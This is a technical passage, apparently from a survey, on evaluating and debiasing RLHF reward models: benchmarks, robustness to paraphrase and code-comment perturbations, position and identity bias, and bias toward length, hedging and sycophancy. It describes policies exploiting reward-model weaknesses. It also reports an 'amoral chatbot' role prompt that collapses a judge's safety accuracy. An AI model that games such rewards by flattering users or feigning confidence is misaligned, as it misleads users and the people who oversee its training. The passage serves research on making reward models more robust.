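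Benchmark scores were much less closely linked to how well policies performed after training. The team trained Tulu 3 policies with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a Tulu 3 model trained with DPO. Scores below that range did help identify poor reward models.

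Some reward models with higher benchmark scores produced worse policies, mostly because their lineage differed from the policy's. The policy was a Tulu 3 model, while these reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares Tulu 3's pretraining but not its later training. Reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO also did worse. The effect of lineage remained when the team repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty. The team advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, rather than use the published model directly.

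*RM-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.55 between its scores and the results of PPO-trained policies, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But the comparison covers only four policies, which another team had trained, each with a different reward model. A correlation of 0.55 could arise by chance about 7% of the time. This evidence is too weak to show that one benchmark predicts the results of policy training better than the other.

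Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained policies. Their benchmark is called PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations). It combines 16,038 votes from LMArena users with questions whose answers a program can check. To find out which measurements matter, the team ran this experiment:

1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
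2. Nine leading reward models each scored all the responses. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a random lower-ranked response became the rejected one.
3. The team trained a separate policy on each of the nine datasets with DPO.
4. LMArena users compared the policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

The best policy was rated 1,216 and the starting model 1,178, so people would choose the policy's answer about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the starting model, but those differences were within the margin of error.

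Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies, so developers couldn't use RewardBench to choose among the top models. The correlation doesn't show that a high score does harm. The team had picked models that were already near the top of RewardBench, so their scores differed little, and small differences can produce a correlation in either direction.

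Accuracy on individual LMArena votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77 when averaged across all categories. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.80, when only a reward model's weaker categories were considered. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots predicted almost nothing.

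The correlation of 0.77 is based on only nine policies, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measurements, which makes the best one look better than it is. LMArena users supplied both the benchmark's votes and the final judgments, so the result may partly reflect similar preferences in the two groups. The two most successful reward models, both called Athene, came from a team that included Frick.

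### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer one reason why accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a policy learns. Reinforcement learning makes a response more probable if its reward is above the average for that prompt, and less probable if it is below. If all the rewards are nearly equal, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly. Learning therefore depends on the *reward variance*, which is how much the scores vary across the responses the policy itself writes.

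Suppose a policy chooses among four responses with equal probability. The simplest form of policy training changes each response's raw score in the policy's output layer in proportion to

π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − average reward].

The table shows this change for two reward models. The true order of quality is A, B, C, D.

| Response | First model's reward | Change | Second model's reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
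| A | 1.03 | +0.004 | 2 | +0.25 |
| B | 1.02 | +0.001 | 3 | +0.50 |
| C | 1.01 | −0.001 | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | 1.00 | −0.004 | −1 | −0.50 |

The first model ranks all six pairs correctly, but its variance is only 0.0001. The second ranks A and B in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 83%, but its variance is 2.5. One training step of this size raises the chance that the policy writes A or B from 50% to 50.1% with the first model and to 68% with the second.

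The second model's speed advantage may not last. With enough training, its policy would settle on B, while the first model's policy would slowly move toward A. Best-of-N needs no training, so the first model would pick A immediately. This may be one reason benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than policy training results.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Razin's group tested the theory on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

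Multiplying every score by 100 raises the variance but doesn't fix the problem, because it has the same effect as making the KL penalty 100 times weaker, so the policy may drift further than developers want. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so it would make the two models' updates in the example about equally large. But if the tiny differences between the first model's scores were noise, GRPO would magnify the noise too.

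### Changing the wording but not the ranking

A reward model can be accurate on a benchmark's exact text and still rank the responses differently when the wording changes. Wu and colleagues changed RewardBench's text in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Some changes add text from a template, some imitate ordinary noise such as typing errors, and some target code, mathematics or safety. The researchers tested seven scalar-type models and three generative judges, all from 2024.

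The table shows accuracy before and after some of the changes for two of Skywork AI's models.

| Change | Scalar model, 8B | Judge, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors from neighboring keys | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrased prompt and responses | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Some letters replaced with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| "Bad" written after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
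| "Bad" after each correct line, "good" after each wrong one | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| Each program followed by the other, which never runs | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

Several of these results are well below the 50% expected from guessing. The models apparently treated the comments as evidence of quality. The extra text alone didn't cause the errors, since accuracy didn't fall when "bad" appeared in both programs. A prompt that told the model to play an amoral chatbot lowered a different 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on safety questions from 91% to 8%.

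The changes also reordered the models. The scalar-type model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead after 18 of the 28 transformations.

Part of the drop for paraphrases may come from flawed paraphrases rather than from the reward models. Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand. A paraphrase can correct the mistake that made one response worse, or remove the detail that made the other one better. The code comments don't have this problem, because they don't change how either program runs.

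### Training on paraphrases

To make reward models more consistent, Wu and colleagues add a term to the training loss. For a response y with human rating s and a paraphrase y′, the loss is

[r(x, y) − s]² + α[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]².

The first term pulls the score toward the rating, and the second pulls the scores of the response and its paraphrase together. The researchers set α to 10. If the rating is 3, the response scores 2.5 and the paraphrase scores 2.1, the loss is 0.25 + 10 × 0.16 = 1.85. Without the first term, a model could reduce the loss to zero by giving every response the same score, which would make the scores useless.

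They trained models on HelpSteer2 with and without the extra term. Each cell shows accuracy before and after the transformations.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | With the paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The extra term lowered accuracy on the original text by 2 to 6 points but raised it on the transformed text in every category except safety. Most of the transformations were quite different from paraphrases, so the model had learned to handle more than reworded sentences. Adding the paraphrases as training examples with the same ratings helped less.

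The team also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses. Llama 3 70B, which had written the paraphrases, judged the picks and preferred those of the more consistent model in up to 59% of comparisons. The advantage is small, and human judges might not share this preference.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use two other kinds of training pair. The first contains a response and a version of it in which a language model has improved or damaged a single quality, such as accuracy, which teaches the reward model that the quality matters. The second contains two responses to an unrelated prompt, labeled a tie so that the reward model learns not to favor the longer or neater response when neither answers the question. The researchers report better results than their baselines on reWordBench.

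### Swapping the order of the responses

Unlike scalar models, judges that read two responses together may favor one because of the order in which they appear. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured this by having GPT-3.5 answer 80 questions twice and asking judges to compare each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the questions, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude v1 for 24%. When GPT-4's verdicts conflicted, it usually favored whichever answer came first.

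Those pairs were unusually close in quality, and order matters more when pairs are close. Wang, Li and colleagues found the same pattern in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023). GPT-4's verdict depended on the order for 46% of questions when it compared the chatbot Vicuna with ChatGPT, but for only 5% when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca, a much weaker model. All of these judges are now old, so the figures are a reason to test a new judge but don't predict how it will behave.

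A single accuracy figure can hide how much a judge's verdicts depend on the order of the two responses. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs, right in only one order on 30, and wrong in both on 10. With a random order for each pair, its expected accuracy is 75%. However, it picks the same response in both orders on 70% of pairs, including the 60% where it is right both times.

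### Adding a statement about identity

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding a short statement such as "I am a woman." to the start of a response changes which response a reward model prefers. They trained reward models on votes from Reddit forums, including one for legal advice. Each model takes both responses as input together, so they compared its scores for the two possible orders to keep position from determining the result.

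The first test compared two copies of the same response that differed only in the prefix. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model preferred the copy beginning "I am a woman." to the one with no prefix 98.8% of the time, and to the one beginning "I am a man." 90% of the time.

The second test added prefixes to responses of different quality. Without prefixes, the model's accuracy on legal advice was 79%. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse response lowered accuracy to 61%, and adding it to the better response raised accuracy to 88%. Adding "I am black." to the worse response lowered accuracy by 15 points. On a forum about workplace problems, accuracy fell to 47.08% when the better response began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman."

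The preferences seem to come mainly from the training data. Before training, the base models favored different groups, but after training on the Reddit votes they all favored the same ones. Models trained on HH-RLHF instead preferred responses without a prefix.

These results don't show how a reward model treats users who mention their own identity, because the prefixes were in the responses. On an advice forum, a statement of identity might also suggest that the writer has relevant experience, but that doesn't justify preferring a worse answer.

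To reduce the effect of the prefixes, Kumar and colleagues added three copies of each training pair with random prefixes and the original label. The prefixes then affected accuracy much less, and accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed about the same. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, though less than training with statements about gender did.

### A test procedure

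A developer can combine these tests before using a reward model:

1. Hold out whole prompts, along with all their responses. If some pairs from a prompt are in the training data, the model may already have seen the responses on which it is tested.
2. Collect new responses from the policy that the reward model will score. For questions with checkable answers, Frick and colleagues sample 32 responses per prompt and mostly drop prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% are correct, because those reveal little. Label some open-ended responses by hand as well.
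3. Measure accuracy on pairs, then pick the best of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses. If the quality of the picks falls as the number grows, the reward model is overrating some rare responses. Many models showed this pattern on PPE's coding questions.
4. Paraphrase the responses, change their layout and add irrelevant text, first to both responses and then only to the worse one. Have people check a sample to make sure the better response is still better. For models that read both responses together, test both orders.
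5. Calculate the variance of the rewards for each prompt, using the policy's own responses and the scale and KL penalty planned for training.
6. Train a small policy with each of the two or three best reward models, and have people compare the results.

A report of test results should give the accuracy for each category, not only an average, and the margin of error. With 160 prompts, as in the precise-instructions part of *RewardBench 2*, a score of 66% has a margin of about 7 points either way, so a lead of 3 or 4 points is weak evidence that one model is better.

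For the perturbation tests, the developer should measure both how many verdicts changed and how far accuracy fell. If 20 verdicts out of 100 go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 10 points, even though the new wording changes 30 verdicts.

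## Finding and removing bias toward length, style and agreement

Reward models can change their rankings when the wording of a response changes but its quality doesn't. A common cause is a *spurious feature*, a property such as length that correlates with preference in the training data but doesn't make a response better.

### How a spurious feature gets into the scores

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from Skywork AI's 2024 dataset. When only one response in a pair used jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time.

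A reward model can lower its Bradley–Terry loss by using even a pattern this slight. If jargon were the only difference it could detect between the responses in these pairs, it would minimize its loss by scoring the response with jargon log(0.544/0.456) = 0.18 higher, which predicts a 54.4% chance of that response being preferred. A model that also detects real quality gives jargon whatever weight still helps it predict the labels.

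Using the scores then amplifies the pattern. If two responses are otherwise equal, the one with a bonus of 0.18 ranks first every time, rather than 54.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning amplifies the pattern further, because the formula for the best policy in the section on DPO multiplies a response's probability by e^(r/β). With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.18 multiplies the probability of a response with jargon, relative to an equally good plain one, by about six.

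Length is the best-documented bias. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that length correlated with both the labels in preference datasets and the learned rewards, and that RLHF raised rewards largely by making responses longer. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

### Comparing models and people on edited responses

A correlation between length and score doesn't prove that length raises the score, because longer responses may also contain more information. Bharadwaj's group tested five features separately by editing responses:

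1. A language model rewrites a response to add padding, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vague claims.
2. It rewrites the result again without the added feature. Both versions are now rewrites, so traces of the rewriting itself are less likely to affect the comparison.
3. The reward model scores both versions.
4. Three people compare the same two versions, for 100 pairs per feature.

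The group tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork dataset. They measured how often each model chose the version with more of the feature, and how often it disagreed with most people. The models chose agreeable responses about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of the individual pairs.

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50%, which is worse than chance. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and disagreement was lowest for this feature. Three general language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the agreeable response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

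On the edited pairs, the reward models tended to choose the response with more of a feature (an average correlation of +0.36), while people slightly tended to choose the one with less (an average of −0.12).

To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues used *counterfactual data augmentation*. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the other response as the preferred one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs, along with some LMArena data.

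| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Agreement | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

RewardBench scores barely changed. The two increases are cases of *overcorrection*. The original models chose agreeable responses slightly less often than people did and chose lists about as often, so training them to avoid these features moved them away from people's preferences. Overcorrection is likely with this design because the feature is always in the losing response of the new pairs.

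### Newer models can penalize length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: three from Skywork AI's 2025 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one that the Open Assistant project released in 2023.

The length test used grade-school math problems. Each model compared wrong solutions (184 words on average) with correct ones (171 words), and then with padded versions of the correct ones (477 words). The first two columns of results show how often the model chose the correct solution. The other two cover the hedging and agreement tests described below.

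| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution | Accuracy lost to hedging | Sides with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
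| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |

The older model had the usual bias toward length. It did no better than chance when the solutions were about equally long, and did well only when the correct one was longer. The four newer models had the opposite bias. A correct solution shouldn't score below a wrong one because it is padded, though it may deserve a lower score than a concise correct one. Fein's group attributes the reversal to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for long responses.

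The hedging test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers on four sets of questions. Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On math questions, Skywork's Llama model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the direct one higher. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

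In the agreement test, the user's message suggested an answer. The test used only questions on which the reward model had ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion, so the model did not need one to pick out the correct answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time.

The order of options in the prompt also affected the scores. The newer models favored answers listed first, and the older one favored answers listed last.

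### Favoring the style of particular language models

Fein's group also tested whether reward models favor text that resembles the output of a particular language model. A language model gives a high probability to text like its own, but also to ordinary text that any model would find probable. The researchers therefore calculated

style match = log probability per byte under one model − median of the same figure under nine others.

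If Qwen gives a response a log-probability of −0.50 per byte and the median for the other models is −0.60, the style match is +0.10, so the text is more typical of Qwen than of the others. The study then correlated style match with reward across 4,800 responses written by 24 language models.

The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. The largest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and how typical the text was of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in reward ranks. All five reward models, including the two built on Llama, gave higher scores to text typical of this Qwen model, so a preference for the reward model's own base model doesn't fully explain the pattern.

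The researchers treat these correlations as a bias, but they didn't hold quality fixed, and responses typical of a capable model may also be better. They also combined scores from different prompts, even though those scores aren't on a common scale. The results are a good reason to check for style effects when choosing a reward model, but they don't show how much of the correlation is unjustified.

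### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Retraining a reward model for every new bias is expensive. Fein and colleagues instead change the last hidden state before the scoring layer reads it:

1. Collect pairs that differ mainly in one feature, such as padded and concise versions of the same correct solution.
2. Average the hidden states of the padded versions, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p.
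3. For each new response, measure how far its hidden state h extends in that direction and subtract that part:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

4. Apply the original scoring layer to h′.

The setting α controls the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes the direction completely. In the earlier three-number example, the scoring weights were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and responses A and B scored 1.2 and 0.4. If the length direction were the third number, removing it would change A's hidden state from (0.5, −1, 2) to (0.5, −1, 0) and B's from (1, 0.6, −0.2) to (1, 0.6, 0). Their scores would become 0 and 0.52, so B would score higher than A.

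With a linear scoring layer, this correction is the same as changing the weights once, here from (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.2, 0), so it adds no computation when the model scores responses.

Removing the length direction raised the Allen Institute model's accuracy on padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on short ones stayed at about 81%. The older model's accuracy on padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which shows that it had been relying on length. In the hedging test, removing a direction for uncertainty cut the average accuracy loss from 22.6 points to almost zero.

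The right removal strength differs between models. In another test, the group added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the level each model preferred and whether the answer was correct. For Skywork's Qwen3 8B model, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For its Llama model, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half strength left it unchanged. The direction evidently contained useful information about correctness in the Llama model.

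Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers' statistical test rules out a loss of 5 points or more, but the first and fifth models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart, so a developer choosing among leading models would want a test that can rule out smaller losses.

### Results with best-of-N

Fein's group tested whether the correction improves the responses that a reward model selects by having a small Llama model write 64 responses to each prompt. On 807 new math questions, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward within a prompt from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from the older reward model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the newer ones changed by more than 0.2 percentage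 points.

On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, the group used a judge to compare each corrected model's choices with those of the original, and adjusted the win rates for length. The corrected version won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four models but only 46.2% for the Allen Institute model, which had already leaned slightly toward short answers.

The newer models therefore do have a length bias, but removing it made little difference to which math answers they picked. The bias may matter more in reinforcement learning, where a policy can produce answers of much more extreme lengths than those in 64 ordinary samples from a small model.

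### Biases that resisted

Removing a direction for agreement didn't work reliably. On math questions, it made the Allen Institute model side with a user's wrong answer more often (88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%). On questions the model would otherwise get wrong, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 96.3% of the time before the removal and 27.6% after.

Another test helps explain the failure. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the reward models' hidden states. On the newer models, the classifiers distinguished padded from concise solutions almost perfectly, and removing one direction usually reduced their accuracy to near chance. They were much worse at distinguishing agreement with a correct user from agreement with an incorrect one. Reward models seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so removing one also removes the other. The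 classifiers detected model style only moderately well, and Fein's group concludes that removing a single direction can't correct that bias either.

### What the other remedies assume

A *length penalty* subtracts a fixed amount per token, so it penalizes an extra sentence as much in a legal analysis as in a one-line answer. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. This allows for a curved relationship between length and reward but still uses the same curve for every prompt.

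ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains two scoring layers on the same hidden states, one to produce a score that correlates with length and the other to produce a score that doesn't. Developers discard the length layer before reinforcement learning. If longer answers in the training data really are better on average, this also discards some information about quality.

RRM (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), unrelated to the RRM judges in an earlier section, adds training pairs that mix responses from different prompts. A response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two responses to other prompts count as a tie. A long, neatly formatted response then wins in some pairs and loses or ties in others, so its appearance is less useful for predicting the label. The method assumes that a quality matters only if it depends on the prompt, so it could weaken preferences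 for qualities that are nearly always good, such as clear writing.

Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues from the previous section, relies on a language model to identify the qualities that matter and to change one without changing the others.

PRISM (unrelated to the dataset of that name) deals with several features at once. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, use the loss

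L = −log σ(Δ − λ₁K) + λ₂R,

where Δ is the usual difference in scores. K measures how similar the two responses are in their spurious features. For one feature Φ it is

K = exp(−[Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected)]² / ω²),

where ω sets how quickly similarity falls. Suppose Φ is length in hundreds of words and ω is 1. If two responses differ by 20 words, K is 0.96, and if they differ by 200 words, it is 0.02. K therefore acts as a margin, like the one in the section on losses, and demands a wider gap when the responses have similar lengths and the label must reflect something else.

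The penalty R is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each feature in a training batch. A correlation of 0.5 with length adds 0.25, and R is zero only when every correlation is zero. Ye and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than the baselines on out-of-distribution tests, but their theory assumes that spurious features and real quality are completely separate.

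| Remedy | Main assumption | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Every extra token is equally bad | Answers leave out necessary detail |
| Post-hoc calibration | Length affects rewards in the same way for all prompts | The bias remains or reverses within a prompt |
| ODIN | Quality doesn't depend on length | Thorough answers lose credit |
| Adding the feature to rejected responses | The feature never helps | Overcorrection |
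| RRM | Only qualities tied to the prompt matter | Generally good qualities lose weight |
| Crome | A language model can identify and edit each quality | Flawed edits teach the wrong lesson |
| PRISM | Developers can measure every spurious feature | Unmeasured features remain |
| Removing a direction | The direction contains little useful information | Accuracy falls, as in the agreement test |

These methods' developers tested them on different models and data, so the published results don't give a reliable ranking.

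### Corrections that pass a test and fail in use

The usual check for length bias combines responses to many prompts and correlates their rewards with their lengths. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and the two measurements can disagree:

| Prompt | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 words | 1 |
| 1 | 200 words | 0 |
| 2 | 200 words | 2 |
| 2 | 300 words | 1 |

The correlation across all four responses is exactly zero, yet the reward model picks the shorter response to both prompts.

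Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this problem with post-hoc calibration. When AlpacaEval responses to all prompts were pooled, calibration lowered the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, so it appeared to work. But among responses to the same prompt, the three Skywork models went from favoring longer responses to favoring shorter ones, and the Allen Institute model, which already favored shorter ones, did so more strongly. In three of these four newer models, the bias was larger after the correction than before.

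On math problems, the same calibration produced the opposite bias. It made all four newer models favor longer solutions, and the accuracy of the Allen Institute model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Correcting one bias can also increase another, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO and Skywork's Llama reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

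| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how often it does.

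The paper also proves that no score on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the test includes the true rewards. In the proof, changing only the starting policy produces all three outcomes, with the same reward model, correction and test set. Developers therefore need to examine what a policy does with the corrected rewards. Lamparth's group recommends running best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run from at least two starting policies, and tracking length, confidence and agreement as well as correctness. None of the 30 published works on bias correction that the group reviewed, including Fein's, reported enough to establish that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere.

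### When length is a real sign of quality

An answer may be longer because it includes a necessary step, an exception or a warning. Disagreeing with someone can also take more words than agreeing. Lamparth's group examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts by Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Penalizing length could therefore favor flattery, although agreement didn't change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

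Testing whether padding alone changes the ranking is therefore better than aiming for zero correlation between length and reward. A developer can write two longer versions of a response, one with repetition and one with useful detail, and have people confirm which additions help. The reward model should score the detailed version above the repetitive one, and it shouldn't score a padded correct answer below a wrong one.

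If a correction makes the selected responses worse, the developer can try a weaker version. Suppose the reward rises by 0.5 for every 100 words. Instead of subtracting the full 0.5 per 100 words, the developer can subtract 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 and measure the true quality of the policy's responses with each setting. If any setting beats the uncorrected model, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing information about quality, and the developer needs a different way to separate padding from useful detail.

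## Performance on new tasks, domains and languages

A reward model that relies on a spurious feature can do well on data like its training data and fail when the data changes. When developers apply the model to a new task, the prompts and responses usually change together, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which change caused it.

### Changing prompts and responses separately

To separate the effect of changing prompts from that of changing responses, researchers can build four test sets from the same pairs: the originals, one with new prompts, one with new responses, and one with both. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues did this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) by machine-translating English posts (the prompts) and summaries (the responses) into French, Spanish and German. They tested an Open Assistant reward model trained on English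 summaries.

| Posts (prompts) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the posts lowered it by only 2. Calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often they are right, rose with translated summaries because confidence fell less than accuracy. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the translations, which can blur the difference between a good summary and a slightly worse one.

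In a separate test, LeVine's group inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, which let them control the size of the shift. Accuracy fell as they changed more words, and again fell further when they changed the summaries than when they changed the posts. Even completely random posts lowered accuracy less than the group expected, which suggests that the model judged many summaries without relying much on the post. Translation had about the same effect as changing 15% of the words.

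The group doesn't claim that random words represent any real-world shift. With enough random words, even the better summary becomes nonsense, so the original label may no longer be correct. The test can therefore show whether a reward model is more sensitive to changes in prompts or in responses, but not how accurate it would be on, for example, legal questions. It also covers only one model and one task.

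LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which is high when both scores are low. Given one fully translated pair and one English pair, this measure was higher for the translated pair about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the zero point of the scores can differ between prompts, so low scores don't always mean that a pair is unfamiliar.

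In the comparison by Lin and colleagues described earlier, new prompts and new responses both hurt implicit reward models more than scalar ones.

### Testing which rule a reward model has learned

A reward model trained on ordinary questions might learn to prefer responses that follow the instruction, accurate responses, or responses that read like helpful text on the internet. These criteria favor the same response in most training pairs, so researchers need pairs where they favor different responses to find out which one the model learned.

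Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, built 69 tests, each with one dataset for training and a different one for testing. Many of the tests simply make a large change in subject, difficulty or format. Others are *probing* tests, designed to expose a particular wrong rule:

- After training on ordinary instructions, the model judges responses to science questions that ask for an incorrect answer. A model that has learned to prefer accuracy will choose the wrong response.
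- In one training set, the preferred response is always the shorter one. In the matching test set, it is always the longer one.
- Some test prompts mention a reward, such as $100, for disobeying the instruction.

A reward model built on LLaMA 30B did well on many of the large changes. After training on Python problems, it picked the better answer to 84% of US history questions. After training on easy visual puzzles, it was right on about 75% of much harder ones. It did much worse on the probing tests, where it often preferred the disobedient response when the prompt offered a reward. Larger models did better on the large changes but, on average, no better on the probing tests.

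Part of the explanation may be that the reward model favored text its base model rated as probable. The researchers compared it with a rule that requires no training, picking the response with the lower *perplexity*, meaning the one the base model predicts better. The reward model's choices matched this rule on 70% of test pairs but matched the correct labels on only 66%. However, it may not have used probability directly, because when the rule worked well on the training data, the reward model was only slightly more likely to share the rule's mistakes on the test data. The researchers suggest that reward models more easily learn features that are common in pretraining text, but they call their evidence for this weak.

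To measure what training adds, the group calculates

(S − Z) / T,

where S is accuracy on the test set after training on the other dataset, Z is the accuracy of the perplexity rule, and T is roughly the best accuracy the model can reach with training on the test domain itself. If S is 60%, Z is 55% and T is 94%, the result is about 5%.

The 15 hardest tests form a benchmark called GENIES, on which the highest possible average is about 48%. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, averaged 4%. Mass mean shift, which scores responses along the direction that separates the average hidden states of good and bad responses, averaged 12%. LoRA was more accurate when the training and test data came from the same domain, at 94% compared with 86%, so accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to which method would transfer better. Even mass mean shift was near or below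 chance on 6 of the 15 tests.

The models are old, and many of the worse responses are deliberately bad answers generated with ChatGPT. Some of the success across subjects may come from recognizing such answers, which would be less useful on ordinary mistakes.

Other evidence on transfer between subjects is mixed. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues described earlier, scalar models trained on chat transferred well to code but poorly to mathematics. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues conclude that many, especially scalar ones, can lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

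### Using a reward model from another language

Collecting preference data in every language is expensive. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model trained on comparisons or ratings in one language can improve a policy that writes in another. Their experiments covered summarization in six languages and chat in three, using base models pretrained on many languages.

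A reward model trained in one language can usually improve a policy in another. In human evaluations of some language pairs, people preferred the improved responses to those of the starting policy more than 70% of the time. For summaries chosen by best-of-N, an AI judge preferred the improved version 58.8% of the time on average across all 30 pairs of different languages. Machine-translating the training data to build a new reward model in the policy's language did no better, at 57.5%.

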